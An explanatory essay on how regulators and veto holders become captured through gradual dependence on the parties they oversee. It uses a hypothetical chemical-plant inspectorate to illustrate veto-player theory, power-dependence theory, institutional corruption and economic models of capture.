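# Capture through accumulated dependency: how oversight bodies and veto holders lose their independence

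## Oversight bodies, vetoes and independence

Oversight bodies check people and organisations that hold power. Regulators license factories, auditors examine company accounts, and courts can strike down laws. Political scientists and economists call such a body captured when it comes to serve the party it should be checking. Capture can begin with a bribe or a political deal. It can also develop slowly, even when everyone in the body is honest, because the body relies on that party for money, staff, information or tools.

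In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an inspectorate has the power to close a chemical plant, and the plant cannot restart its reactor after any maintenance stop until an inspector signs off. But the pressure and temperature readings come from a control system that the plant bought and configured, and only the plant's own engineers know how to interpret it. At each restart, the inspector therefore relies on a plant employee to explain what the screen shows.

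The inspectorate here is the *overseer*, the body charged with checking another, and the plant is the *overseen party*. The inspectorate is also a *veto holder*, because the plant needs its signature before it may act. Its *dependence* is its reliance on the plant for something it needs and cannot readily get elsewhere. If a nearby consultant could read the same instruments, the inspectors would be using the plant's engineers without depending on them. *Own capacity* is the share of the necessary work that the overseer can do without the overseen party. If a restart calls for ten checks and the inspectors can do four alone, their own capacity is 40 per cent. Governments have two common remedies when inspectors and plants become too close. *Rotation* means moving inspectors to other plants after a fixed or random period. *Monitoring* means having someone other than the plant check the inspectorate's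 own conduct and dependence.

An *effective veto* requires a holder with the legal power to refuse, the information to know when to refuse, and the willingness to do it. An inspector without the legal power can only complain. An inspector who cannot read the gauges signs without knowing whether to refuse. Even an inspector who can read them may sign anyway, expecting the engineers to stop answering questions after a refusal.

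### Independence in law and in practice

In 1788, defending the draft US Constitution, Alexander Hamilton wrote in *No. 79. The Judiciary Continued*, one of the Federalist Papers, that "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will." He was writing about judges, who may have to rule against the legislature. If the legislature decided each year what judges would live on, he saw no hope of keeping the two apart. He ranked a fixed provision for judges' support second only to permanent office as a guarantee of their independence, and he complained that the state constitutions lacked precise safeguards on this point.

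The protection Hamilton defended is one-sided. According to the CliffsNotes study guide *Summary and Analysis Section XII*, Congress may not cut a federal judge's pay while the judge holds office, but it may raise it, so it can still use pay as a reward. The protection also covers only money, while Hamilton's reasoning applies to anything an overseer cannot work without, including an inspector's ability to read a pressure gauge, which a guaranteed salary does not provide.

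Modern statutes protect regulators in much the same spirit. *Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012) lists the usual provisions, which cover how the head and board members gain and lose their posts, whether politicians can overrule the agency's decisions, its legal status, and how far it controls its own finances and organisation. These provisions make up an agency's formal, or legal, independence. Its actual independence is the degree to which it makes day-to-day decisions without politicians interfering through inducements or threats, and without considering politicians' preferences.

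Hanretty and Koop examined whether formal independence leads to actual independence among regulators in seven sectors, from energy to food safety, across seventeen Western European countries. Actual independence is very hard to measure, so they used turnover among agency chiefs as a proxy. They counted how often a new chief arrived within six months of a change of government, and measured how quickly chiefs turned over in general. Formal independence was an important determinant of actual independence, as were the rule of law and the number of separate actors who must agree before politicians can punish or reward a regulator.

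Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, compared 16 Western European agencies using fuzzy-set analysis, which tests whether conditions are necessary or sufficient for an outcome. Formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. This conflicts less with the previous finding than it seems to, because legal protection could still make agencies more independent on average, even if some protected agencies lack independence and some unprotected ones have it. But nobody can tell how independent an agency is from its statute alone.

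Busuioc's *Accountability, Control and Independence*, drawing on interviews with senior practitioners, concluded that some European Union agencies have far less autonomy than their legal rules grant because others continue to exercise controls over them. Custom also affects independence. US law requires a president who removes an inspector general, the internal watchdog of a government department, to give 30 days' notice and a substantive reason. Michael Gilbert, a law professor at the University of Virginia, told the university's Karsh Institute that inspectors general also came to be protected by a norm. Ronald Reagan infuriated both parties by dismissing a group of them on taking office, and it became the norm for presidents to keep them. If that norm lapses, inspectors general will be weaker even if the statute stays the same.

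The law that protects an oversight body can also change in a day. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court ruled six to three that Congress may not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates business conduct, from being dismissed at will by the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes similar provisions at dozens of other commissions as now legally precarious. Governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, kept their protection in a separate ruling the same day, which Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls narrow. The trade commission kept its powers over companies, but its members have less reason to feel safe when they use those powers against the president's wishes.

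Most of this evidence concerns independence from politicians, so it is less useful for judging the plant inspectorate's independence from the firms it regulates. Hanretty and Koop deliberately leave independence from regulated firms out of their measure. Studies that do look at firms are less reassuring. Thatcher, in *Regulation after delegation*, found that European regulators were well insulated from elected politicians but that the evidence on their relations with business was more mixed. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, extend the "neither necessary nor sufficient" verdict to independence from regulated industries.

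Regulators that are more independent of politicians may be less independent of industry. Maggetti found that regulators were more independent of politicians in countries where dense networks connect firms with one another and with government, the opposite of what he had expected. One explanation is that a regulator that relies on industry has less need to rely on ministers, or in Maggetti's words, "An agency cannot be a servant of two masters". If that is right, an inspectorate could score well on every test of political independence while taking its views from the plant's engineers.

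### Veto players and the absorption rule

Secure tenure keeps a veto holder in its seat but does not guarantee that its veto constrains anyone. The political scientist George Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defined a veto player as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is required to change the status quo. More veto players generally make change harder, and so does greater distance between their positions. But under the absorption rule in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000), a veto player whose preferences fall within the range of the others' preferences has no effect on which changes are possible. Tsebelis calls such a player absorbed, or mute.

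An example with three players shows why. Suppose the plant wants to run its reactor at a higher pressure than its licence allows, and any increase needs the consent of the owner, the industry ministry and the inspectorate. Each has a preferred increase and favours proposals closer to it. A player with preferred point *x* accepts a proposal *y* over the status quo *q* when |*y* − *x*| < |*q* − *x*|. The status quo is an increase of zero, so each player accepts any increase above zero and below twice its preferred figure.

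| Player | Preferred increase | Accepts any increase below |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate, before capture | 2% | 4% |
| Ministry | 8% | 16% |
| Owner | 15% | 30% |
| Inspectorate, after capture | 10% | 20% |

Before capture, only increases below 4 per cent can win all three signatures, and the inspectorate sets that limit. The ministry's veto has no effect, because its position lies between the other two and anything that satisfies both the inspectorate and the owner also satisfies the ministry. If the inspectorate's preferred increase then drifts to 10 per cent, the inspectorate sits between the ministry and the owner, and the limit rises to 16 per cent, now set by the ministry. The inspectorate still has its formal veto, but Parliament could abolish it without changing which increases pass.

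The damage grows if the owner drafts the application. Tsebelis points out that a player who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer can pick the outcome it likes best among those the others will accept. Before capture, the owner has to settle for a little under 4 per cent, but afterwards it can get its ideal of 15 per cent.

The rule holds for disputes with any number of dimensions. Suppose that player A sits inside the region enclosed by the other players' preferred points, yet blocks a proposal X that all of them prefer to the status quo. A plane at right angles to the line from the status quo to X, through its midpoint, separates the points nearer to X from those nearer to the status quo. The other players all prefer X, so their preferred points lie on X's side of the plane, as does the whole region they enclose. A blocks X and so lies on the other side, which contradicts the assumption that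 A is inside that region.

Tsebelis's example is the French presidency. President Mitterrand, facing a right-wing majority in parliament, refused to sign the government's ordinances, and the majority had to bring the same measures back as ordinary bills, over which he had no veto. When the president and the majority come from the same camp, the president is absorbed as a veto player, and his signature on an ordinance makes no practical difference.

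Tsebelis was writing mainly about presidents, chambers and parties, and he took their positions as given. Applying his rule to the inspectorate assumes that dependence shifts the position from which it acts. This can happen without the inspectors changing their minds. If they would lose the engineers' help by refusing, they may accept increases that they privately dislike, and the same proposals get through. Absorption alone is also no sign of wrongdoing, since the ministry's veto in the example made no difference from the start and nobody had captured the ministry.

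The model also leaves out what the veto holder knows. An inspectorate that still prefers a 2 per cent increase will approve one of 12 per cent if the engineers tell it that the figure is 3. Like all such models, according to Ganghof (2003), it assumes that an actor with veto power will use it to further her interests. The absorption rule can therefore show how a seat stops counting once its holder's position has moved, but not whether the holder understood the application or dared to refuse it.

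### Capture, abolition and earned trust

*Capture* is a lasting shift in an overseer's decisions away from its mandate and toward the interests of the party it oversees. The definition doesn't depend on motive, so capture can occur without anyone paying anything. A bribe for one signature is a single corrupt act and not capture in itself, though it may be part of a lasting pattern.

Openly abolishing an oversight body or cutting its powers is also different from capturing it. Rangoni (2022), in *National de-delegation in multi-level settings*, uses "de-delegation" for cases where politicians curb an independent regulator by reversing or revising the powers they gave it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the US Congress could abolish the independent commissions, break them up or take back their powers. Whether or not such a step is wise, people can see it happen and oppose it.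 Capture is harder to spot, in large part because it leaves the body's legal powers in place.

*Earned trust* is the hardest to tell apart from capture, because from outside the two can look identical. It means fewer refusals because the overseer, well informed and free to refuse, has found the conduct good. Suppose the inspectorate turned down 20 of 100 restart requests in its first year and 5 of 100 in its tenth. The number of refusals is a product:

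refusals = requests × share that are faulty × share of the faulty ones that inspectors recognise × share of those that they are willing to refuse

In the first year, 20 requests were faulty, and the inspectors recognised and refused them all. In the tenth year they refused only 5, and several explanations fit that number equally well. The plant may have improved, so that only 5 requests were faulty and the inspectors refused all of them, in which case it has earned their trust. Alternatively, 20 requests may still have been faulty. The inspectors may have recognised all 20 but dared to refuse only 5, or they may have been willing to refuse all 20 but recognised only 5, because the engineers who explained the readings had learned what to leave out. Either of these last two patterns is capture if it lasts.

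A veto holder may refuse very little because its veto is strong. Tsebelis describes a period in which France's Constitutional Court moderated governments of both left and right. Parliamentary majorities copied the Court's exact wording into particular laws so that it would not invalidate them, which left it little to refuse. Similarly, a plant that expects an honest inspector will replace a faulty valve before it files its request.

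To distinguish between these explanations, someone needs evidence from outside the plant of how many approved requests were faulty. A second team could re-examine a random sample of approvals with its own instruments, or compare them with later accidents. A sample with no faulty requests would show that the plant's conduct was good this year, but not whether the inspectors could still recognise a bad request or would still refuse one.

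## How dependence builds up and a veto weakens

An inspectorate can lose the skill to recognise a bad request, and the nerve to refuse one, even if nobody sets out to corrupt it. On the dependence view of capture, this happens because the inspectorate needs more and more from the plant, and whoever supplies what it needs gains power over it. This theory of power comes from the sociology of small groups, and management researchers later applied it to organisations.

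### Power as the other side's dependence

Emerson (1962) argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* that power belongs to a relation between two actors, who may be people or groups, and comes from what each needs from the other. He objected to the habit of treating power as something a person or group has, because calling someone powerful is empty unless one says over whom.

He made the dependence of B on A a matter of two quantities. It rises with how much B wants the things that A can grant or deny. It falls with how easily B can get them elsewhere, counting what the alternatives would cost. The power of A over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. Emerson then equated power with dependence, once in each direction:

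power of A over B = dependence of B on A

power of B over A = dependence of A on B

He left the exact formula for dependence to be settled by experiment and specified only whether each factor raises or lowers it. If A is the plant and B the inspectorate, the plant's power over the inspectors grows when they need its pressure readings more, and shrinks when a nearby consultant can supply those readings.

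Power in this sense is a potential that shows only when A asks for something B would rather not give. A plant that submits only sound requests could hold a lot of power over its inspectors for years, and even its own managers might not know it.

Emerson used children at play to illustrate how such power becomes apparent. A and B are each other's only playmates, so they have equal power. Then C moves into the neighbourhood and befriends A but not B. A now needs B less, while B needs A as much as ever. Emerson predicted that B would say yes more often, A would notice, and A would slowly come to dominate, without any of the children necessarily understanding why.

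He thought such lopsided relations unstable, and he derived four moves that bring them back toward balance. An inspectorate that depends on its plant could make any of them:

- It could stop wanting what the plant supplies, for instance by giving up on pressure checks and inspecting only the fire exits.
- It could find other sources, such as a control engineer of its own or a university laboratory.
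- It could make the plant want more from it. Emerson had in mind giving status to the stronger side, and a published safety rating that customers respect might do the same work.
- It could join forces with others and so leave the plant nowhere else to turn. Several regional inspectorates might agree that none of them will license an owner who withholds data from any of them.

An inspectorate can restore the balance by giving up pressure checks, because it then doesn't need anybody's readings, but it also stops fulfilling its mandate.

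Emerson distinguished all four moves from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker side changes its values so that giving in hurts less. It remains just as dependent and is still exposed to the next demand. For example, an inspector who has waived a valve test three times may decide that the test was always excessive, which moves him closer to the plant's position. Cost reduction is therefore one reason a veto holder's position might drift until Tsebelis's absorption rule applies.

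### Importance, discretion and alternatives

The management scholars Pfeffer and Salancik built a theory of organisations on this idea in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). Jaquette's university lecture *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power* sets out their three conditions for one organisation's dependence on another: the resource must be important, the supplier must have discretion over who gets it, and there must be few alternatives.

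A resource's importance depends on its magnitude, meaning its share of everything the organisation takes in or puts out, and its criticality, meaning how well the organisation could carry on without it. Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, points out that a resource may be a tiny part of total costs and still be critical. For example, a file that converts the plant's raw sensor signals into pressures might cost the inspectorate nothing, but the inspectors could not read any gauges without it.

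A supplier's power also depends on its discretion to withhold what others need, which is easy to overlook. Jaquette gives the example of electricity, which every organisation needs but which the electric company cannot simply refuse to sell. Similarly, a plant that must by law hand over its conversion file has much less power than one that shares it voluntarily.

*More than a Metaphor* (Wry, Cobb and Aldrich, 2013) lists money and physical goods, information, and social legitimacy as resources. Legitimacy matters mainly when whoever confers it also controls material resources or information. Praise from the plant's owner therefore gives the owner little power over an inspectorate that needs nothing else from the company.

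### Dependence without a corrupt deal

In his work on the US Congress, the law professor Lawrence Lessig asked when dependence is improper. *Institutional Corruptions* (Lessig, 2013) describes an imaginary country, Lesterland, which resembles the United States except that it holds two elections. Only people named Lester, about 0.05 per cent of the population, can vote in the first. Candidates must do extremely well in it to stand in the second, in which every adult citizen can vote.

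Even without bribes, candidates in Lesterland have a strong reason to please the Lesters, though not so openly that other voters notice. They also have a reason to leave the Lester election alone, since avoiding anything that might threaten the Lesters is what Lessig calls "the safer bet". He argues that campaign donors play the same role in the United States.

Lessig calls this dependence corruption. It belongs to the institution as a whole, and once the conflicting dependence exists, even a member's benign conduct is part of it. In his account, an independent institution still depends on something. An independent court depends on the law, and the framers of the US Constitution wanted a Congress "dependent upon the People alone". By the same reasoning, an inspectorate should depend on its statute and on the facts about the reactor, but its need for the engineers' goodwill conflicts with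 both.

*Institutional Corruption Defined* (Lessig, 2013) compares a corrupted institution to a compass with a magnet beside it, whose needle still moves freely but no longer points where its maker intended. The paper's definition covers influence that is legal, or even ethical by current standards, and that diverts an institution from its purpose or weakens its ability to achieve it. The influence must also be "strategic", meaning that others use it to bring about the deviation. An inspectorate that drifts while nobody exploits the drift falls outside this definition, but it can still be captured, since capture doesn't depend on motive.

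Dennis Thompson, the political theorist whose work Lessig builds on, doubted that improper dependence distinguishes institutional corruption from individual corruption. A politician who depends on a retainer, or on a job for his wife, looks like a case of ordinary individual corruption. Conversely, lobbyists who travel with a politician gain access that other citizens lack, even if he doesn't depend on them for anything. Lessig accepts both points and replies that the categories overlap.

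Thompson and Lessig disagree about how to recognise an improper dependence. Thompson held that one usually has to work out which procedures an institution needs to fulfil its purposes. Lessig thinks there is a shortcut for Congress, because the framers wanted it to have one dependence and it has acquired a second that conflicts with the first. The shortcut doesn't help much with inspectorates, because inspectors are expected to rely on the plant for some of their data. One has to ask Thompson's harder question and decide which checks the inspectors must be able to make independently for their signature to mean anything.

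### The channels of dependence

Money is the channel people notice first because it appears in the accounts, but the amount is a weaker guide to the payer's influence than it seems. Suppose the plant provides 60 per cent of the inspectorate's budget. If a statute fixes the levy and the tax office collects it, the plant's owner has no say over the payment. If the owner decides each spring whether to renew a grant, the same sum gives him considerable power. Hamilton's fixed provision for judges works by removing that kind of discretion.

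Careers can tie the whole inspectorate to the plant, as well as individual inspectors who hope to work there one day. In Nienhüser's summary of Pfeffer and Salancik, appointments are the main mechanism of outside control. Whoever controls critical resources influences the choice of senior staff and tends to favour people of similar background. Inside an organisation, power goes to the unit that copes best with its most pressing problem. If the inspectorate's worst problem is getting the plant's data on time, the staff who get on with the plant's engineers will solve it and rise, even if the plant never lobbied for them.

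Organisations often try to manage a party they depend on by giving it a seat on their board, which Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, describe as trading sovereignty for support. An inspectorate may even make this trade with the plant, for example by putting one of the plant's engineers on its technical committee. Davis and Cobb add that by the 1990s, company executives tended to think it a bad idea to co-opt a supplier through a board seat, because directors owe the company a legal duty of loyalty.

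An effective veto requires the ability to see a fault and the willingness to act on it, and information affects both. Pfeffer and Salancik described methods organisations use to avoid outside demands, and a plant could use all of them on its inspectors. According to Nienhüser, an organisation can create the illusion that it has already met a demand, suppress information or make it harder to obtain, and help define the criteria by which others judge whether it has complied. It can also exaggerate how much others depend on it. The weaker side acts on the dependence it perceives, so inspectors who wrongly believe that only the plant can interpret the gauges will behave as if that were true.

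Delegating technical work weakens an oversight body more slowly. When the plant runs the pressure test and the inspector reads the report, the inspectorate loses practice at testing as well as data. A court order could recover the data within days, but it could not make an inspectorate that last ran a test eight years ago ready to run one the next week.

Shared systems link the other channels of dependence. Suppose the plant gives the inspectors accounts on its own monitoring platform, and over time they keep their notes there, build their checklists around its screens and train new staff on it. Other platforms exist, but switching would mean rewriting procedures and perhaps losing old records. Emerson insisted that any assessment of dependence include what it would take to switch to an alternative, so a substitute that exists but is impractical to adopt reduces dependence very little.

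### How dependence accumulates

Dependence can start with a decision that an auditor would approve. Suppose an inspectorate employs two people to run pressure tests that the plant's engineers also run, and the results agree for three years. Dropping the inspectorate's tests would save two salaries and do no visible harm.

Then the skill of testing is lost because nobody uses it. One of the testers retires and the other moves to a different department. Their successors learn to read the plant's reports, because that is now the job, and eventually nobody in the building can explain how a careless test differs from a careful one.

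Substitutes for the plant disappear next. A private laboratory that used to calibrate the inspectorate's instruments stops offering the service because no orders are coming in. The inspectors want the readings as much as before but have fewer ways to get them without the plant. In Emerson's terms, this gives the plant more power over them, even though the plant has done nothing.

At this point the inspectorate has more to lose from a refusal. The engineers may answer more slowly afterwards or stop volunteering explanations, and the inspectorate cannot finish its other checks without their help. The engineers don't need to make a threat, because an inspector who once waited three weeks for a routine answer after a refusal will remember the delay.

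So the inspectors begin to avoid refusals in advance. They drop queries that might lead to one, or tell the plant informally how to word a request so that it passes. Giving way may also bring more requests of the same sort because, as Nienhüser explains, other parties judge their chances by how well earlier attempts succeeded. By now the files show few refusals and cordial relations, as they would if the plant had earned its inspectors' trust. Unlike a repeated exchange of favours, this process does not require either side to give the other anything in return.

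Rebuilding capacity may be harder than losing it was. Pfeffer and Salancik expected people who gain power by controlling a resource to keep it after the need for that resource has passed. Nienhüser cites several studies in support, including one of 67 companies over 22 years. Poor results made senior managers more likely to lose their posts, but powerful managers were better able to keep theirs. In the inspectorate, staff who rose because they could get answers from the plant would have little reason to welcome a laboratory that made them less necessary.

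### A worked illustration

A gradual decline can end in an abrupt change of behaviour. In this invented example, the inspectorate's own capacity starts at 0.9 and falls by 15 per cent each year. Its loss from refusing a request is 100 × (1 − own capacity), in the same units as the harm that the request would do. The inspectorate refuses whenever the harm it sees is greater than this loss.

Every year the plant submits a request that would cause a harm of 50. In one version, the inspectors see all of that harm. In the other, the plant supplies the evidence and the inspectors see only 80 per cent of the harm, or 40.

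| Year | Own capacity | Cost of refusing | Inspectors see 50 | Inspectors see 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 10.0 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 1 | 0.765 | 23.5 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 2 | 0.650 | 35.0 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 3 | 0.553 | 44.7 | Refuse | Approve |
| 4 | 0.470 | 53.0 | Approve | Approve |

With full information, the inspectors refuse in year 3 and approve in year 4. The only change between those years is another 15 per cent decline, the same as in every earlier year. There is no bribe, threat or new director. If a fifth of the harm is hidden from the inspectors, they approve a year earlier, in year 3.

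The veto also fails for small harms first. The inspectors stop refusing a harm of 20 in year 1, but they never stop refusing a fully visible harm of more than 100, because their loss from refusing cannot rise that high. An inspectorate that still blocks an occasional outrageous request may therefore have lost its veto over moderate ones, and its most famous refusal would be poor evidence of its independence. Plant managers who understood this could keep their requests within the limit, which in year 4 would be a harm of 53, or about 66 if they also controlled the evidence.

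To keep refusing a harm of 50, the inspectorate needs capacity of its own above 0.5, or above 0.6 if it sees only 80 per cent of the harm. Halting the decline in year 2 would be enough in both versions. The steady 15 per cent decline is the least realistic part of the example, because a small body probably loses capacity in sudden drops, as when its only metallurgist resigns.

### When the plant needs the inspectorate too

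In Emerson's theory, dependence can run both ways, but the example covers only the inspectorate's dependence on the plant. The plant also depends on the inspectorate, because it cannot restart without a signature. Davis and Cobb describe mutual dependence between General Motors and its supplier Fisher Body. General Motors could not readily buy car bodies in volume elsewhere, and Fisher sold most of its output to General Motors, so each had power over the other. An inspectorate with a legal veto might seem to have at least as much power as the plant.

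Whether the inspectorate can use its veto as leverage depends on how much discretion it has. Suppose the law lets it refuse only restarts that it finds unsafe. It then cannot punish slow answers by withholding approval of a sound request, however badly the plant needs that approval. Meanwhile, no law obliges the engineers to be prompt and helpful. Power to demand better data, with penalties for delay, would do more to balance the relationship than a broader veto would.

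Mutual dependence can also do good. Gulati and Sytch (2007) studied how two large US car makers dealt with their suppliers, and separated joint dependence (the sum of the two sides' dependence on each other) from asymmetry (the difference). The car makers got better results from relationships with high joint dependence, in part because the two sides worked together more and exchanged better information. Contrary to their predictions, being the less dependent side made a car maker's results worse, and a supplier being less dependent made no difference to them.

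This is a difficulty for anyone who treats all dependence as a weakness. But it transfers badly to oversight, because a car maker and its supplier both want parts that fit, and neither has the job of refusing the other. Gulati and Sytch also cite psychological research in which people who depended heavily on a relationship tended to interpret their partners' ambiguous behaviour favourably. That habit prevents quarrels between business partners, but the inspector in the control room is there to question ambiguous readings.

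A stronger party may have its own reasons for restraint. Piskorski and Casciaro use data on profit rates in American industries from 1977 to 1992 to argue that power imbalances shrink the gains from exchange, and shrink them faster the more the two sides depend on each other. Beyond some point, the total shrinks so much that the stronger side gets less than it would have as an equal, despite taking a larger share. A plant might hold back from pressuring its inspectors for this reason, but their veto would not be effective if it lasted only as long as the plant's restraint.

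An inspectorate also answers to a ministry, courts and newspapers, and it may oversee a dozen plants whose data it can compare. In their book, Pfeffer and Salancik argue that organisations face conflicting demands from many parties and cannot satisfy them all. Wry and colleagues think this is the book's most distinctive idea and that later researchers mostly neglected it. A calculation that covers only one inspectorate and one plant will overstate the danger wherever the other parties' demands counter the plant's influence.

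### Refusing despite the cost

People sometimes refuse out of duty, whatever it costs them. The worked example can include this by having the inspectors count every unit of harm to the public twice. A fully visible harm of 50 then weighs 100 with them, and they never approve it, because the cost of refusing never quite reaches 100. If they see only 80 per cent of the harm, it weighs 80, and they refuse through year 9 but give way in year 10. A sense of duty can keep inspectors refusing for a long time, but they cannot respond to harm they do not see.

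Dependent parties also take countermeasures. Nienhüser describes a study of company founders who relied on employees with rare skills. Some recruited more people with the same skills, and some offered benefits that tied the valued staff to the company. *Resource Dependence Dynamics* uses data on advertising agencies to show that mergers between agencies set off reactions among the clients and other business partners they shared. It predicted that these partners would withdraw, depending partly on their alternatives.

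An inspectorate could do the same, so the dependence view has to explain why it often would not. One plausible reason is that a founder stands to lose his own money if a key employee leaves, whereas an inspectorate's savings show up in this year's budget and its loss of skills goes unrecorded until something goes wrong. If so, bodies that measure their own capacity every year should lose less of it.

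### What would count against the dependence view

Resource dependence research, a tradition in management scholarship that Pfeffer and Salancik began, offers the view qualified support. Nienhüser judges the theory well confirmed overall. For instance, Israeli managers whose companies sold more to the state were more willing to meet hypothetical demands from it. But he also reports that the effects are often very weak and explain little of the variation, that the theory's founders and their associates did much of the confirming work, and that journals are reluctant to publish null results. Moreover, the Israeli companies depended on the government. Evidence that a state can pressure its suppliers makes it more plausible that a plant can pressure its inspectors, but does not establish it.

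Critics have more often faulted the theory for vagueness than for contrary results. Casciaro and Piskorski (2005), in *Power imbalance, mutual dependence, and constraint absorption*, called it more an appealing metaphor than a foundation for testable research, and proposed a reformulation. Wry and colleagues examined every article in 29 leading journals that cited the 1978 book up to 2011. They found that most cited it only ceremonially, although studies of particular topics such as mergers had largely supported its predictions. Nienhüser points out that when the supply of critical resources changes, the theory allows power to shift accordingly but also allows the powerful to keep their power anyway.

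Applied to overseers, that looseness would be fatal. A believer could put every approval down to dependence and every refusal down to dependence that had not yet gone far enough, and a theory that explains every lenient decision in this way explains none of them. It has to rule something out. Any of these findings would count against it:

- Overseers lose much of their own capacity and go on refusing the same share of faulty requests, as judged by outsiders who re-examine the files.
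- Refusals of faulty requests fall before the dependence begins, which would point to a bargain or a shared outlook as the cause.
- Teams that rely on the plant and teams that do not, within one inspectorate and with similar cases, grow lenient at the same rate.
- An independent laboratory opens, or a new law compels the plant to hand over its data, and the decisions stay as they were.

The comparison between teams has to follow individual teams or decisions. Davis and Cobb warn that much of the early evidence on mergers and shared directors compared whole industries, and a pattern across groups may not hold for their members. Industries with dependent regulators could have more lenient decisions overall even if the dependent regulators were stricter than the others.

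If a new laboratory changes nothing, a defender of the view could say that the inspectors no longer want to refuse because their values have adjusted to years of giving way, as we would expect from Emerson's idea of cost reduction. That may be true, but it can be tested with new recruits. Inspectors who joined after the laboratory opened never had to accommodate the plant, so they should refuse more of the same faulty requests than their longer-serving colleagues do.

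## Capture as a bargain

A better-known theory holds that overseers serve the parties they oversee because both sides gain from it. The plant gets approvals it should not have, and the inspectors get something in return. Economists have developed this idea in the most detail, but its precursor was a description of how regulators age.

### The life cycle of a regulator

In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the political scientist Marver Bernstein argued that the federal commissions regulating American industries passed through four stages. During gestation, a grievance builds until Congress passes a law. The young commission is zealous but inexperienced, and the firms it regulates outmanoeuvre it. By maturity, the public has lost interest and the commission routinely avoids conflict with the industry. In old age, it mainly protects the firms.

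More than one mechanism could produce the pattern Bernstein described. A commission in its third decade might agree with the industry because it hears from nobody else, which is close to the dependence view. Or it might have tacitly agreed to leave the firms alone if they stopped fighting it.

The decline may not be permanent either. Weingast (1978) built a model in which politicians serve a mass group, such as consumers, as long as its members vote on the issue. When those voters lose interest, producers dominate the agency's policy, but a captured agency can revive if the issue starts to win votes again. An agency's age matters in this model only because voters tend to lose interest over time.

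### Stigler's market for regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit." He doubted that regulators started out with good intentions and then declined. Firms want regulation because the state can do what they cannot, above all keep out new competitors. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let in a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

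Industries often ask for rules when they could ask for money. By Stigler's figures, quotas on imported oil cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year, and refiners would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. But a cash subsidy would have attracted new refiners, and the existing ones would have had to share it with them.

The buyers in this market are industries and the sellers are political parties, which need votes and resources. Stigler had to explain why consumers lose even though they outnumber producers. Suppose a rule gives ten firms £1 million each and costs ten million households £1.50 each. The households lose £15 million in total, which is more than the £10 million the firms gain. But no household will spend an evening studying a rule to save £1.50, and each firm can afford a full-time lobbyist. An essay in ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of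 Chicago's Stigler Center, traces this part of the argument to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that compact groups organise more easily than large, scattered ones.

Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to them. He expected limits to be looser where farmers owned many lorries, where rail journeys were long (so that lorries competed less with trains), and where the roads were good. All three patterns appeared for four-wheel lorries, and together they explained about half the variation between states. For six-wheel lorries they explained about a quarter, and the effect of road quality was not statistically significant. Texas and Louisiana provided more direct evidence, because they allowed a lorry to carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served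 two or more and so competed with the trains.

His second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave results that he called not robust. Neither test looked inside a regulatory agency, and both are better evidence that organised groups influence the law than that they usually control it. Another ProMarket essay lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses and gives the famous line about acquisition as the main example.

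Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". His theory is worth distinguishing from capture. If the railways wrote the law that created a commission, the commission is following its mandate when it protects them. Its decisions have not shifted, and the fault lies in the statute.

Stigler also thought it pointless to preach to such commissioners. He wrote that reformers who wanted a different commission would have to change its political support and reward commissioners for something other than their services to the industry. He said much less about how a deal with an individual official would work. An inspector cannot pass a law that keeps out competitors, so it isn't obvious what an inspector could offer the industry.

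### What an overseer can sell

In 1986, the economist Jean Tirole analysed a chain of three parties: a principal, a supervisor and a firm. The principal, such as a ministry, wants good decisions but lacks information. The supervisor, such as an inspector, sometimes finds evidence that the principal would want, and can hide it in exchange for payment from the firm.

*A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) uses a setting in which the stakes are easy to calculate. Suppose the plant wants permission to make a new solvent, which would earn it 10. The process has a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe, and would then do damage of 40. Without any evidence, the ministry should approve, because the expected damage of 4 is less than the gain of 10. If the inspector finds evidence of danger, the ministry should refuse.

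An inspector who hides that evidence therefore secures the approval. The ministry may suspect that his silence means nothing, but without other evidence, approving is still its best choice. His silence is worth 10 to the plant and leaves society 30 worse off.

The remedy proposed in this research is to pay inspectors for evidence that hurts the firm. A bonus slightly above 10 would exceed anything the plant could sensibly offer. The ministry would pay it for at most one application in ten, at an average cost of about 1 per application, and would prevent an average loss of 3. If secret payments lose half their value because the parties need intermediaries or fear discovery, a bonus of 5 is enough.

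The scheme works less well if inspectors can invent evidence, because they might report nonexistent dangers to collect the bonus, or threaten to do so unless the plant pays them. De Chiara and Schwarz assume that neither can happen.

A ministry can also reduce what a firm gains from the regulator's silence. Laffont and Tirole (1991) found in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* that the right response to the risk of capture is to reduce the stakes that interest groups have in regulation. Suppose a water company's true cost is 60 per household, but the ministry believes it may be 80. If the ministry pays a fixed price of 80, the company gains 20 per household when the regulator hides the true figure, and it can share that gain with him. If the ministry reimburses actual costs instead, the company gains nothing from hiding the figure and so has no gain to share.

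Reimbursement leaves the company with no reason to cut its costs. Economists call such a contract low-powered because the company keeps little of what it saves. Laffont and Tirole concluded that the threat of capture pushes governments toward contracts of this kind. In their model, capture can make regulation worse even if no official takes a bribe, because governments give up some efficiency to prevent capture.

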